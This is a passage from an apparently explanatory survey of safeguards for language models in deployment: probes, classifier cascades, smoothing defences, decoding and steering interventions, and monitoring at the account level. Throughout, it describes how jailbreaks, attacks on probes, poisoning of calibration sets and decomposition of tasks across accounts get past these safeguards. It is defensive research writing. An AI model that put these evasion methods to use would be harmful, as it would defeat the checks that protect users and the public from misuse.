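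Another approach to unfamiliar inputs is to change what the model is processing when the probe is applied. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a 29-token instruction after the user's request, asking the model to classify the request as malicious or benign, and applies the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. The model doesn't have to process the request a second time. The added instruction consistently improved detection on benchmarks the probe had not seen in training.

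### Cascades

A cascade is a sequence of classifiers in which a cheap one checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a costlier one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of checking one exchange at each stage and e is the share that the first stage escalates, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e · c₂

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute (0.33 of 0.43) because it has to process every exchange.

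Halving the share of traffic escalated would only have reduced compute from 0.43 to 0.38, so saving more required replacing the first stage. The final system replaced it with a probe that used almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the total to about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the roughly eightfold saving the team reports.

A cascade can miss some harmful exchanges that the second stage would have caught, because the second stage checks only what the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Developers can compensate by setting the first stage's threshold low. Such a low threshold would be unacceptable in a classifier that blocks answers, but a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation.

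Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a language model. When it sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade relies on the probe being right when its score is extreme, so a disguised attack with a very low score would never reach the language model.

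### Combining a probe with a text classifier

In Anthropic's final system, the probe still counts after it has escalated an exchange. The system combines its score with that of a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier −1, the result is 1.2, or a probability of about 0.77. This combination is called an ensemble, and it helps most when its members make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the small classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers, which takes more compute.

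An experiment on prompt injection suggests that the difference also matters when someone attacks the probe. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attacker with full access to a small open-weight model optimised an attack against a probe on one of its layers. At a 5% false positive rate, the attack cut the probe's recall from 100% to 48%, while the recall of a separate text classifier only fell from 62.5% to 60%. The experiment did not test whether an attacker who knew about both could evade both at once. Such attacks would also be harder for users of a commercial service to construct, because they normally have no access to the activations.

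### What the final system's red-teaming shows

The final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran it as a shadow deployment between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to attack the system and produced one high-risk finding, defined as in the earlier tests. No attack got all eight forbidden questions answered at the half-detail level.

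The table compares this with the three earlier systems. The last column gives the range of true rates compatible with each count at the 95% level, assuming that findings occur independently. These ranges are not from the paper.

| System | Computing cost | Real traffic flagged | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10–32 |
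| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1–32 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3–21 |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1–28 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate of findings, but its uncertainty range overlaps those of the other three. If it were as easy to break as the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce one finding or none nearly half the time. Even compared with the oldest system, a result this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about one time in seven. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and because the team changed the rewards, half of the questions and the protected model between tests.

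Successful attacks were rare on all four systems, and the counts give no sign that the final system is weaker than the earlier ones. The final system needs less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. The evidence for this reduction is far stronger than the evidence on attacks, because it does not depend on a handful of events. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, but still only one request in 2,000.

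The failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the cascade of text classifiers either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an attack that evaded Anthropic's latest deployed biology classifier at least 92% of the time on three Claude models, while reducing the models' capability by less than 5%.

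### Does a probe know more than the model's own refusals?

Probes are appealing partly because a model's activations might show that a request is harmful even when a jailbreak has made the model comply. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open-weight models with 38 detectors that use activations. They assembled 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with violent-sounding words.

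The researchers treated each model's own refusals as a detector and set every other detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. A linear probe at the last token of the request, trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts. A simple classifier trained on the same examples without access to the model's activations caught 32.7%.

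One detector, which used the activations at the last token before the reply begins, did better and caught 44%. But the activations at that point also reflect whether the model is about to refuse. To test whether the detector was measuring the prompt or the decision to refuse, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that followed the decision would be higher in the model that refused, while one that depended only on the prompt would be equally high in both and give a statistic of 0. The statistic was 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, 0.42 for this detector, and between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 detectors at the end of the request.

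The better detector was therefore mostly predicting the model's own decision early. A jailbreak that changes the decision is likely to fool the detector too. Some of the detector's advantage also came from the researchers' method of counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 135 harmful prompts that this method had counted as answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. Many of the others declined in different words or gave a partial or sanitised answer.

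This is strong evidence against treating a simple probe as an independent check for harm, but weaker evidence against the probes in deployed products. The study covered open-weight models of up to 32 billion weights and probes that use a single token position in the prompt. Anthropic's probe scores every token of the answer as well as the request, and its developers trained it on a large set of exchanges that included simulated jailbreaks. Even with equal catch rates, the model and the probe may also catch different prompts. A probe that caught a different third of the harmful requests would still be worth adding, though it would raise extra false alarms.

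### When the model changes and the probe does not

A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so updating the model can break the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models in twelve ways and applied the old probes unchanged. After quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those that separated dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes were the most stable.

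The activations usually still contained the information but encoded it differently. Duan therefore repaired the probes by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and calculating a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, with success defined as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC back above 0.70.

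However, AUROC only measures whether harmful texts score higher than harmless ones, while a deployed probe flags any text that scores above a fixed threshold. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 2, which 1% of harmless prompts exceed, and an update then raises every score by 1. AUROC does not change because the ranking is the same, but the probe now also flags every harmless prompt that used to score between 1 and 2.

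Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons between public versions of open-weight models. In the worst case, between the base version of Mistral 7B and the version trained to follow instructions, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18. In one it fell by more than 90%, but the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 74% to 37%. None of the 18 would have counted as a failure by Duan's criteria.

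Eight of the ten increases came from the half of the study that started from models not yet trained to follow instructions. In most of those comparisons, the update was to a version with that training. Among the nine updates in the other half, which are closer to what a company running a chatbot would install, two caused a doubling and one caused the drop. The two halves also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar rise in false alarms in successors trained on the output of stronger models. The old probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the original models and 38% to 68% on the successors.

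The simplest remedy is to recalibrate. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. This needs no new labels, and in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it, the average false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Mapping the activations back, as Duan did, restored the false positive rate less reliably. With one way of fitting the map, the rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in every comparison.

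Recalibration corrects the false positive rate but cannot restore detection lost in the update. In the Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after recalibration. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is set at about the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise it above nearly all other scores. In a simulation of this attack, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

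A company that trains its own models can avoid most of these problems by fitting a new probe before each release, and Wu and Wei's scaling laws help it estimate how many labels that will take. The risk is greater for a business that runs another developer's open-weight model and installs new versions as they appear. It can recalibrate the probe with harmless prompts alone, but it also has to keep a set of labelled harmful prompts and test every new version on them to check whether the probe still detects attacks.

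## Changing the prompt or the way the answer is generated

Classifiers and probes affect the answer only when a score crosses a threshold. A service can also change how the model produces the answer, by altering the prompt, the probabilities of the next token or the model's activations. This can produce a harmless and still useful answer where a classifier could only block. But many of these methods act on every request, so any loss of quality affects all users, not just the few who trigger a false alarm.

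### Reminders in the prompt

The simplest change is a safety reminder, a few sentences in the system prompt that tell the model to answer responsibly. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested one on Vicuna, a small open-weight model from 2023 with weak refusal training. The reminder cut the success rate from 100% to 42% for an attack optimised by a search algorithm, and from 88% to 48% for an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. A third attack, based on an invented scenario, still worked every time. On Llama 2, which had stronger refusal training, the reminder cut the optimised attack's success rate from 32% to 0%. The reminder added only about 1% to the time per token.

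Longer additions to the prompt can do more harm to ordinary answers. Xu and colleagues also tried adding examples of refused requests. On Llama 2, this stopped all six kinds of jailbreak they tried, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following ordinary instructions, fell from 6.38 to 3.96 out of 10. They suggest that defences that lower scores this much are over-sensitive. On Vicuna, the same examples did not lower the score, but the optimised attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

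A model can ignore a reminder, because the reminder is only more text in the same sequence of tokens as the attack. Later researchers designed attacks specifically against published defences, including some that add wording to the prompt, and most of the defences failed.

### Randomised copies and a majority vote

Optimised attacks often consist of a harmful request followed by a string of odd characters that a search algorithm has chosen. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that these strings are fragile: changing 10% of the characters in a string could bring its success rate below 1%. The paper's defence, also named SmoothLLM, uses this fragility without having to detect whether a prompt contains such a string. It works in four steps.

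1. The software makes N copies of the whole prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which can be another language model or a list of phrases, labels each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. The software takes a majority vote and returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

Robey and colleagues prove how well this works under one assumption, which they call k-instability. It holds that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of its string have changed and succeeds otherwise. Let *a* be the chance that one altered copy has at least k changes in the string. The chance that SmoothLLM returns a harmless answer is then

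P(harmless) = Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)^(N − t)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and the sum runs from t = N/2, rounded up, to N. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the string. Changing 5% of such a prompt means changing 8 characters. For ten copies, the formula gives these results.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Chance that one copy breaks it (*a*) | Chance of a harmless answer after the vote |
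|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% |
| 8 | 0.8% | close to 0% |

Voting raises the chance of stopping an attack if each altered copy of the prompt is more likely than not to stop it, and lowers that chance if each copy is more likely to fail. The proof does not establish how large k is for any real attack, and its assumption is implausible for a jailbreak in ordinary language, because a few typing errors leave the meaning intact. Consistent with this, SmoothLLM brought the success rate of the optimised attack below 1% in experiments, but on Vicuna and GPT-4 it only halved the success rate of the attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language. An adaptive version of the optimised attack did no better than the original. However, the researchers had to aim it at an approximation of SmoothLLM, so this is limited evidence about what a better attack could do.

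If most of the answers are jailbroken, the software returns one of them, even though the judge has already labelled it as harmful. A service with a reliable judge could withhold that answer, or could skip the copies and run the judge on a single ordinary answer. The copies are most useful when the judge makes mistakes, or when the service is meant to return a harmless answer instead of an error message.

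SmoothLLM multiplies the compute needed for an answer by the number of altered copies of the prompt. Ten copies add 900%, whereas the deployable version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%. Using only two copies still cut the optimised attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 52% to 3.1%. However, altering characters makes harmless questions harder to read. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

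Later versions mostly try to reduce this loss. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning, and trains a small network to choose the type of rewrite. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens instead of changing the text. It also notes that most such defences need a second language model to judge answers or paraphrase prompts, which adds computation and gives attackers another model to target. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to any defence that combines answers to altered prompts, and reports that its own version also resists adaptive attacks.

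### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that strengthens an input classifier, which the paper calls a safety filter. The method provides a guarantee that does not depend on the attack being fragile.

Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The software first gives the filter the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. This takes 1 + 20 = 21 filter calls. If the filter flags any of the 21 texts, the software blocks the prompt. An attacker who added 13 tokens gains nothing by it, because the version with 13 tokens removed is exactly the original request. In general, for a harmful request P and a suffix s,

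detection rate of erase-and-check on P + s ≥ detection rate of the filter on P

for every suffix s no longer than the maximum number of tokens erased. The guarantee covers suffixes that nobody has invented yet, and a developer can calculate it without running a single attack.

The guarantee is only as good as the filter's detection of plain requests. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as a filter, and it detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the guarantee was also 92%. A much smaller classifier that they trained for the purpose detected all 120 requests in its test. These requests were openly harmful. If a filter caught only 60% of subtler requests, the guarantee for those would be 60%. The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than 20 tokens or jailbreaks that reword the request, since erasing tokens from a reworded request never recovers a plain version.

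Each extra call also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, erase-and-check would block 19% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99²¹). But the versions are nearly identical, so the errors overlap. Kumar and colleagues tested harmless prompts written by ChatGPT and measured a false positive rate of about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with the smaller classifier.

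The number of calls grows quickly when the attacker can put the added tokens in more places. If the added block of up to 20 tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, the software has to try removing each block of up to 20 tokens, which takes 1,811 calls for a prompt of 100 tokens. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, the software has to try removing every combination of tokens. Even with the small classifier, this took 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, and 20 tokens would require more than 10²⁰ calls. A faster variant for suffixes checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of optimised attacks, but it no longer offers a guarantee.

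### Reweighting the choice of words

A service can leave the prompt as it is and change the probabilities at the sampling step. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used two extra language models for this. They fine-tuned one on acceptable text and the other on toxic text, and combined them with the main model as follows:

log p(new) = log p(main) + β · [log p(safe) − log p(unsafe)] + constant

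The software computes this for every possible next token. The weight β sets the strength of the correction, and the constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each of the main model's probabilities by (p(safe)/p(unsafe))^β and rescaling.

Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is" and the vocabulary has only two words.

| | "stupid" | "tired" |
|---|---|---|
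| Main model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Safe model | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe model | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With β = 1, "stupid" gets 0.6 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.075 and "tired" gets 0.4 × 0.9/0.2 = 1.8. Dividing each by their sum, 1.875, gives probabilities of 0.04 and 0.96. With β = 0.5, the probability of "stupid" would be 0.20, and with β = 2 it would be about 0.001. In a larger vocabulary, words that are equally probable under the safe and unsafe models are multiplied by 1, so the correction mainly affects words that distinguish toxic from acceptable text.

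Liu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 13%. The text became less natural as measured by perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns a text lower probability. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4, but human raters judged the text equally fluent. The method needs the model's probabilities but not its weights, so it also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the team could reach only through OpenAI's interface.

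These results concern users who receive abuse they did not ask for. Toxicity often lies in particular words, so it suits reweighting. Instructions for making a weapon may consist entirely of ordinary words, so reweighting one token at a time has fewer words to target.

SafeDecoding, a defence by Xu and colleagues, gets around this by changing only the first words of the answer. Jailbreaks often work by getting the model to open with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". Xu and colleagues observed that even when an attack succeeds, words like "Sorry" usually still have some probability at the start of the answer. They had the model write refusals to 36 harmful requests and fine-tuned a copy on those refusals. The original model's weights don't change, so SafeDecoding counts as a deployment defence.

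For each of the first two tokens, the software takes the candidates that rank highly in both models and computes

p(new) = p(original) + 3 · [p(copy) − p(original)]

If the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, and the copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the new probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The copy only has to be somewhat more likely to refuse than the original, because the formula triples the difference between them. The original model continues alone after two tokens, so the method adds only 3% to 7% to the time per token.

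On Vicuna, the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak fell from between 40% and 100% to between 0% and 9%. The MT-Bench score dropped from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2. But only the first two tokens are corrected, and the original model can still produce harmful text after them. In 31 of 250 responses, it refused and then gave the harmful help. The success rates miss these cases because Xu and colleagues counted any answer with a stock refusal phrase as safe. They also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 to 5, which avoids this flaw. That rating fell from 4.7 to 1.12 for the optimised attack on Vicuna, so most of the improvement there was real. Xu and colleagues expected attackers to adapt, and proposed choosing the weight and the number of corrected tokens at random to make this harder.

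### Adding a direction to the activations

In its basic form, steering replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a list of numbers of the same length as h, known as a steering vector, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Usually it does this at every token.

Developers compute v from contrasting examples. To steer a model towards caution, for instance, they could write pairs of texts in which one is cautious and the other reckless. They run both through the model, record the activations at the chosen layer, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences over all pairs:

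v = (1/n) Σ [h(cautious) − h(reckless)]

If a layer had only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for the cautious texts and (1, 2) for the reckless ones, v would be (3, −1). Adding half of v to the activations (2, 2) gives (3.5, 1.5). Steering moves the activations along a direction, while a linear probe only measures how far along it they lie. Steering needs no second model and only a few operations per activation, so it adds negligible computation.

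Researchers have used the same method to find a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Adding this direction makes a model more likely to refuse requests, including harmless ones, and changing one behaviour usually affects others too.

### Side effects of steering

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often steering one behaviour changes others. They steered three small open-weight models towards or away from about 50 behaviours, such as conciseness, and had another language model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but the strongest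 exceeded one point on one model. Steering in random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

The side effects of steering are also hard to predict. Steering one model to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues developed a way to forecast side effects from the unsteered model, and it correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the major cases it flagged. These forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they can't replace testing.

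Some side effects of steering weaken the model's defences. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open-weight models towards traits that seem unrelated to refusal, such as openness. Depending on the trait and the model, the jailbreak success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. A version of Qwen with 14 billion weights answered 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". With the same steering and a simple jailbreak, it answered 80%.

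Li and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. They measured the overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In five of the six models, this measure explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed the success of one type of jailbreak. Removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction also reduced the effect, which supports their explanation.

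Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found no positive correlation in their three models between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal across ordinary and borderline prompts, and the two teams steered towards different behaviours, so both results may be correct. But a developer cannot treat low similarity as proof that a vector is safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also notes that removing the refusal direction from a vector does not fully restore the model's safety.

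### Steering only when necessary

One way to limit side effects is to steer only when the activations suggest a problem. The documentation of Vauban, a software package for steering, describes a method called CAST that does this. The software computes how far the activations lie along a chosen direction, which is their projection. It adds αv only if the projection is outside the normal range, so harmless requests mostly run as if no defence existed. A variant, AdaSteer, uses one direction to detect the problem and another to correct it, since the best direction for detection may not be the best for changing behaviour. The condition works like a linear probe and makes the same kinds of error. If a disguised attack has a normal projection, the software does not steer.

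Activation capping, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Assistant Axis*, also adjusts the size of the correction. It addresses cases where a model stops behaving like an assistant and takes on another character. Some jailbreaks cause this by telling the model to play someone who would help with a crime. Lu and colleagues found that it can also happen without an attack, in long conversations about a user's emotional problems or about whether the model is conscious.

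To find the relevant direction, they had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each role, using only answers in which the model fully played the part. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. The result, the Assistant Axis, points from playing a character towards acting as an assistant. With v as this direction, scaled to length 1, capping replaces h with

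h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the projection and τ is its lowest permitted value. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, then min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the software adds 2v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The method had a useful effect only when the team applied it at several neighbouring layers, such as 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B.

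In tests with 1,100 jailbreaks based on playing a character, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave roughly 26% to 35% of them working. The team also used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so capping could work less well on new jailbreaks.

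The team also replayed individual conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama 3.3 70B that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model endorsed the wish. With capping, it identified the distress and gently suggested contact with other people. Needless refusals appear to be a smaller problem than with the refusal direction. Ordinary steering towards the assistant end of the axis slightly increased refusals in some models, but in most cases the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer.

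These experiments covered open-weight models without step-by-step reasoning, and Lu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The model's average ordinary answer was above the English threshold only in English. The cap would therefore change the model's normal behaviour in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with little text online.

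This measures how much the cap would intervene, which might not make the answers worse. Steering itself does carry over to other languages. Strong steering towards the assistant end cut the rate of useful harmful help across nine languages from 51% to 23% on a jailbreak that asks the model to play a harmful character. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the result by only about two percentage points. A developer could therefore probably reuse the English direction but would need to set the threshold separately for each language.

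### Use in products

At least one major developer, Anthropic, alters prompts in its products. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes adding instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier detects possible misuse. This changes how the model answers instead of blocking the request, and it doesn't affect users whose requests aren't flagged. Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for prompt injections when Claude uses its computer-use tool, which lets the model operate a computer by looking at screenshots. If they detect one, Claude asks the user for confirmation before it acts. Anthropic's documentation also advises developers to state in their own system prompts that text from tools, documents and searches is untrusted.

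More has been published about research on steering than about its deployment. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposes monitoring whether a model's personality changes during a conversation by using directions for character traits, which only requires reading the activations. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, described using capping in production as an open challenge.

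The best argument for these methods is that a refusal can itself do harm. Blocking the reply to the user in distress would have prevented the endorsement, but it would also have left that person without an answer. A cap lets the conversation continue and adds almost no computation. A business can use prompt-based methods even if it reaches the model only through another company's interface.

The main argument against steering every answer is that the side effects are hard to measure. A company can count the requests a classifier would block by running it in a shadow deployment. Steering changes the text of nearly every answer, so the company has to compare whole answers and decide which changes matter. Testing on four benchmarks would not show, for example, that answers in Swahili had become less thorough. Steering methods, like probes, also have to be rechecked after every model update.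 Conditional methods reduce this work because they leave most answers unchanged, but they need a reliable detector to determine when to steer. A company with such a detector can also use it to block the answer or add an instruction to the prompt, and both are easier to test.

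## Detecting misuse across many conversations

Someone applying for remote jobs under a false identity might ask a model to draft a cover letter in one conversation and answer interview questions in another. Honest applicants make the same requests, so a defence that judges each conversation separately has no good reason to block either. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites this case from a report on real misuse. To detect it, the provider had to compare many conversations, which requires keeping records of what users have done.

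### The decomposition argument

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that cases like this show a limit of every filter that checks each exchange separately, however accurate the filter is.

1. A user can divide a harmful task into parts that the provider would permit individually.
2. A filter that judges one exchange at a time has access to only one part.
3. The user can combine the answers into the harmful whole.
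4. Therefore the filter cannot prevent the harm unless it also blocks parts that the provider would otherwise permit.

A harmful result can be written as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each eᵢ is a permissible piece and S is the structure that joins them. A filter checks each piece, but only the user knows S.

The first premise holds for some tasks more than others. If a project depends on a step that has almost no legitimate use, a provider can forbid that step with little effect on legitimate users. Brown and colleagues tested the premise with 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3% of them right, because it refused nearly all of them. After a small open-weight model split the questions into innocuous-looking ones, Claude answered 42% of those and declined the rest.

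The third premise is that the user knows how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this is often false. A model will output any letter of the alphabet, for example, but to arrange the letters into a harmful document, a user would already have to know what it contains. In Brown and colleagues' test, the small model also combined the answers, although on its own it did no better than random guessing. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 3% to 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1% to 51% with GPT-5. An attacker can therefore use this method to gain knowledge they did not already have. But picking the right option from a list is much easier than completing a long practical project, and the gain was more modest on a smaller set of cybersecurity questions.

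The second premise is the easiest to undermine, because a provider can link a user's conversations through their account. The user can then spread the work over several accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that each new account takes effort and may require new payment details, and that switching accounts can itself look suspicious. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes that users can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products.

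Misuse is harder to detect when an attacker spreads the work over several providers. No company has the others' logs, and an open-weight model run on the attacker's own computer leaves no log with any provider. However, an attacker has most reason to use the strongest model for the parts that weaker models cannot do, so the most revealing requests may still go to a single company. This becomes less likely as more companies offer comparable models.

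The argument therefore implies that a better classifier is not enough on its own if it checks only one exchange at a time, but divided tasks may still be detectable. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend user monitoring and access controls, which security practitioners have long used for problems that no filter can solve.

### Keeping track of an account

Brown and colleagues measured how much a user's history helps detect misuse. On single requests from divided tasks, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks.

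The simplest way to use a user's history is to give a classifier their most recent requests, up to about 100. This fails if the user makes so many harmless requests that the revealing ones are no longer among the most recent. Brown and colleagues instead stored each user's 30 highest-scoring requests and had a language model judge them together. Suppose 20 of a user's 400 requests, evenly spread, belong to a harmful project. The last 100 requests would include about 5 of them, while the store could hold all 20 if few harmless requests scored higher.

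With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of harmless requests still raised every classifier's false positive rate. The test was harder than ordinary traffic in one respect, because the harmless requests were also about sensitive subjects. But malicious users are far rarer on a real service, so this level of accuracy would not justify automatic bans.

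A service can also keep a running risk score for each account. A simple version is

R(t) = γ · R(t − 1) + s(t)

where s(t) is the sum of the day's classifier scores and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old evidence fades. With γ = 0.9, a score loses 96% of its weight in 30 days. Without fading, the total would penalise people simply for using the service a lot. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, someone with 10,000 exchanges will collect about five false flags. Fast fading, on the other hand, helps an attacker who works slowly.

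When an account's history is too long for a model's context window, a language model can summarise each conversation and later summarise the summaries. If an account has 2,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, the full text comes to 10 million tokens, but summaries of 100 tokens each come to 200,000. However, the model has to leave details out of each summary before anyone knows which ones will matter.

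Much of this work can happen offline, after the user has received the answers. Offline review does not delay responses, so it can use slower and more capable models than a filter that runs during the conversation can. Although the user keeps the answers already given, the review can stop them from getting the rest of the help they need for a long project.

### Adding up weak signals

Evidence about an account usually consists of many signs that mean little individually. The likelihood ratio of a sign is the share of malicious accounts that show it divided by the share of ordinary accounts that do. If the signs are independent, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication:

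final odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is malicious and that one account shows all five signs in the table. The figures are invented.

| Sign | Malicious accounts | Ordinary accounts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malice so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several refused requests in a week | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.05% |
| Many questions about software flaws | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.2% |
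| Refused requests resubmitted in new words | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.2% |
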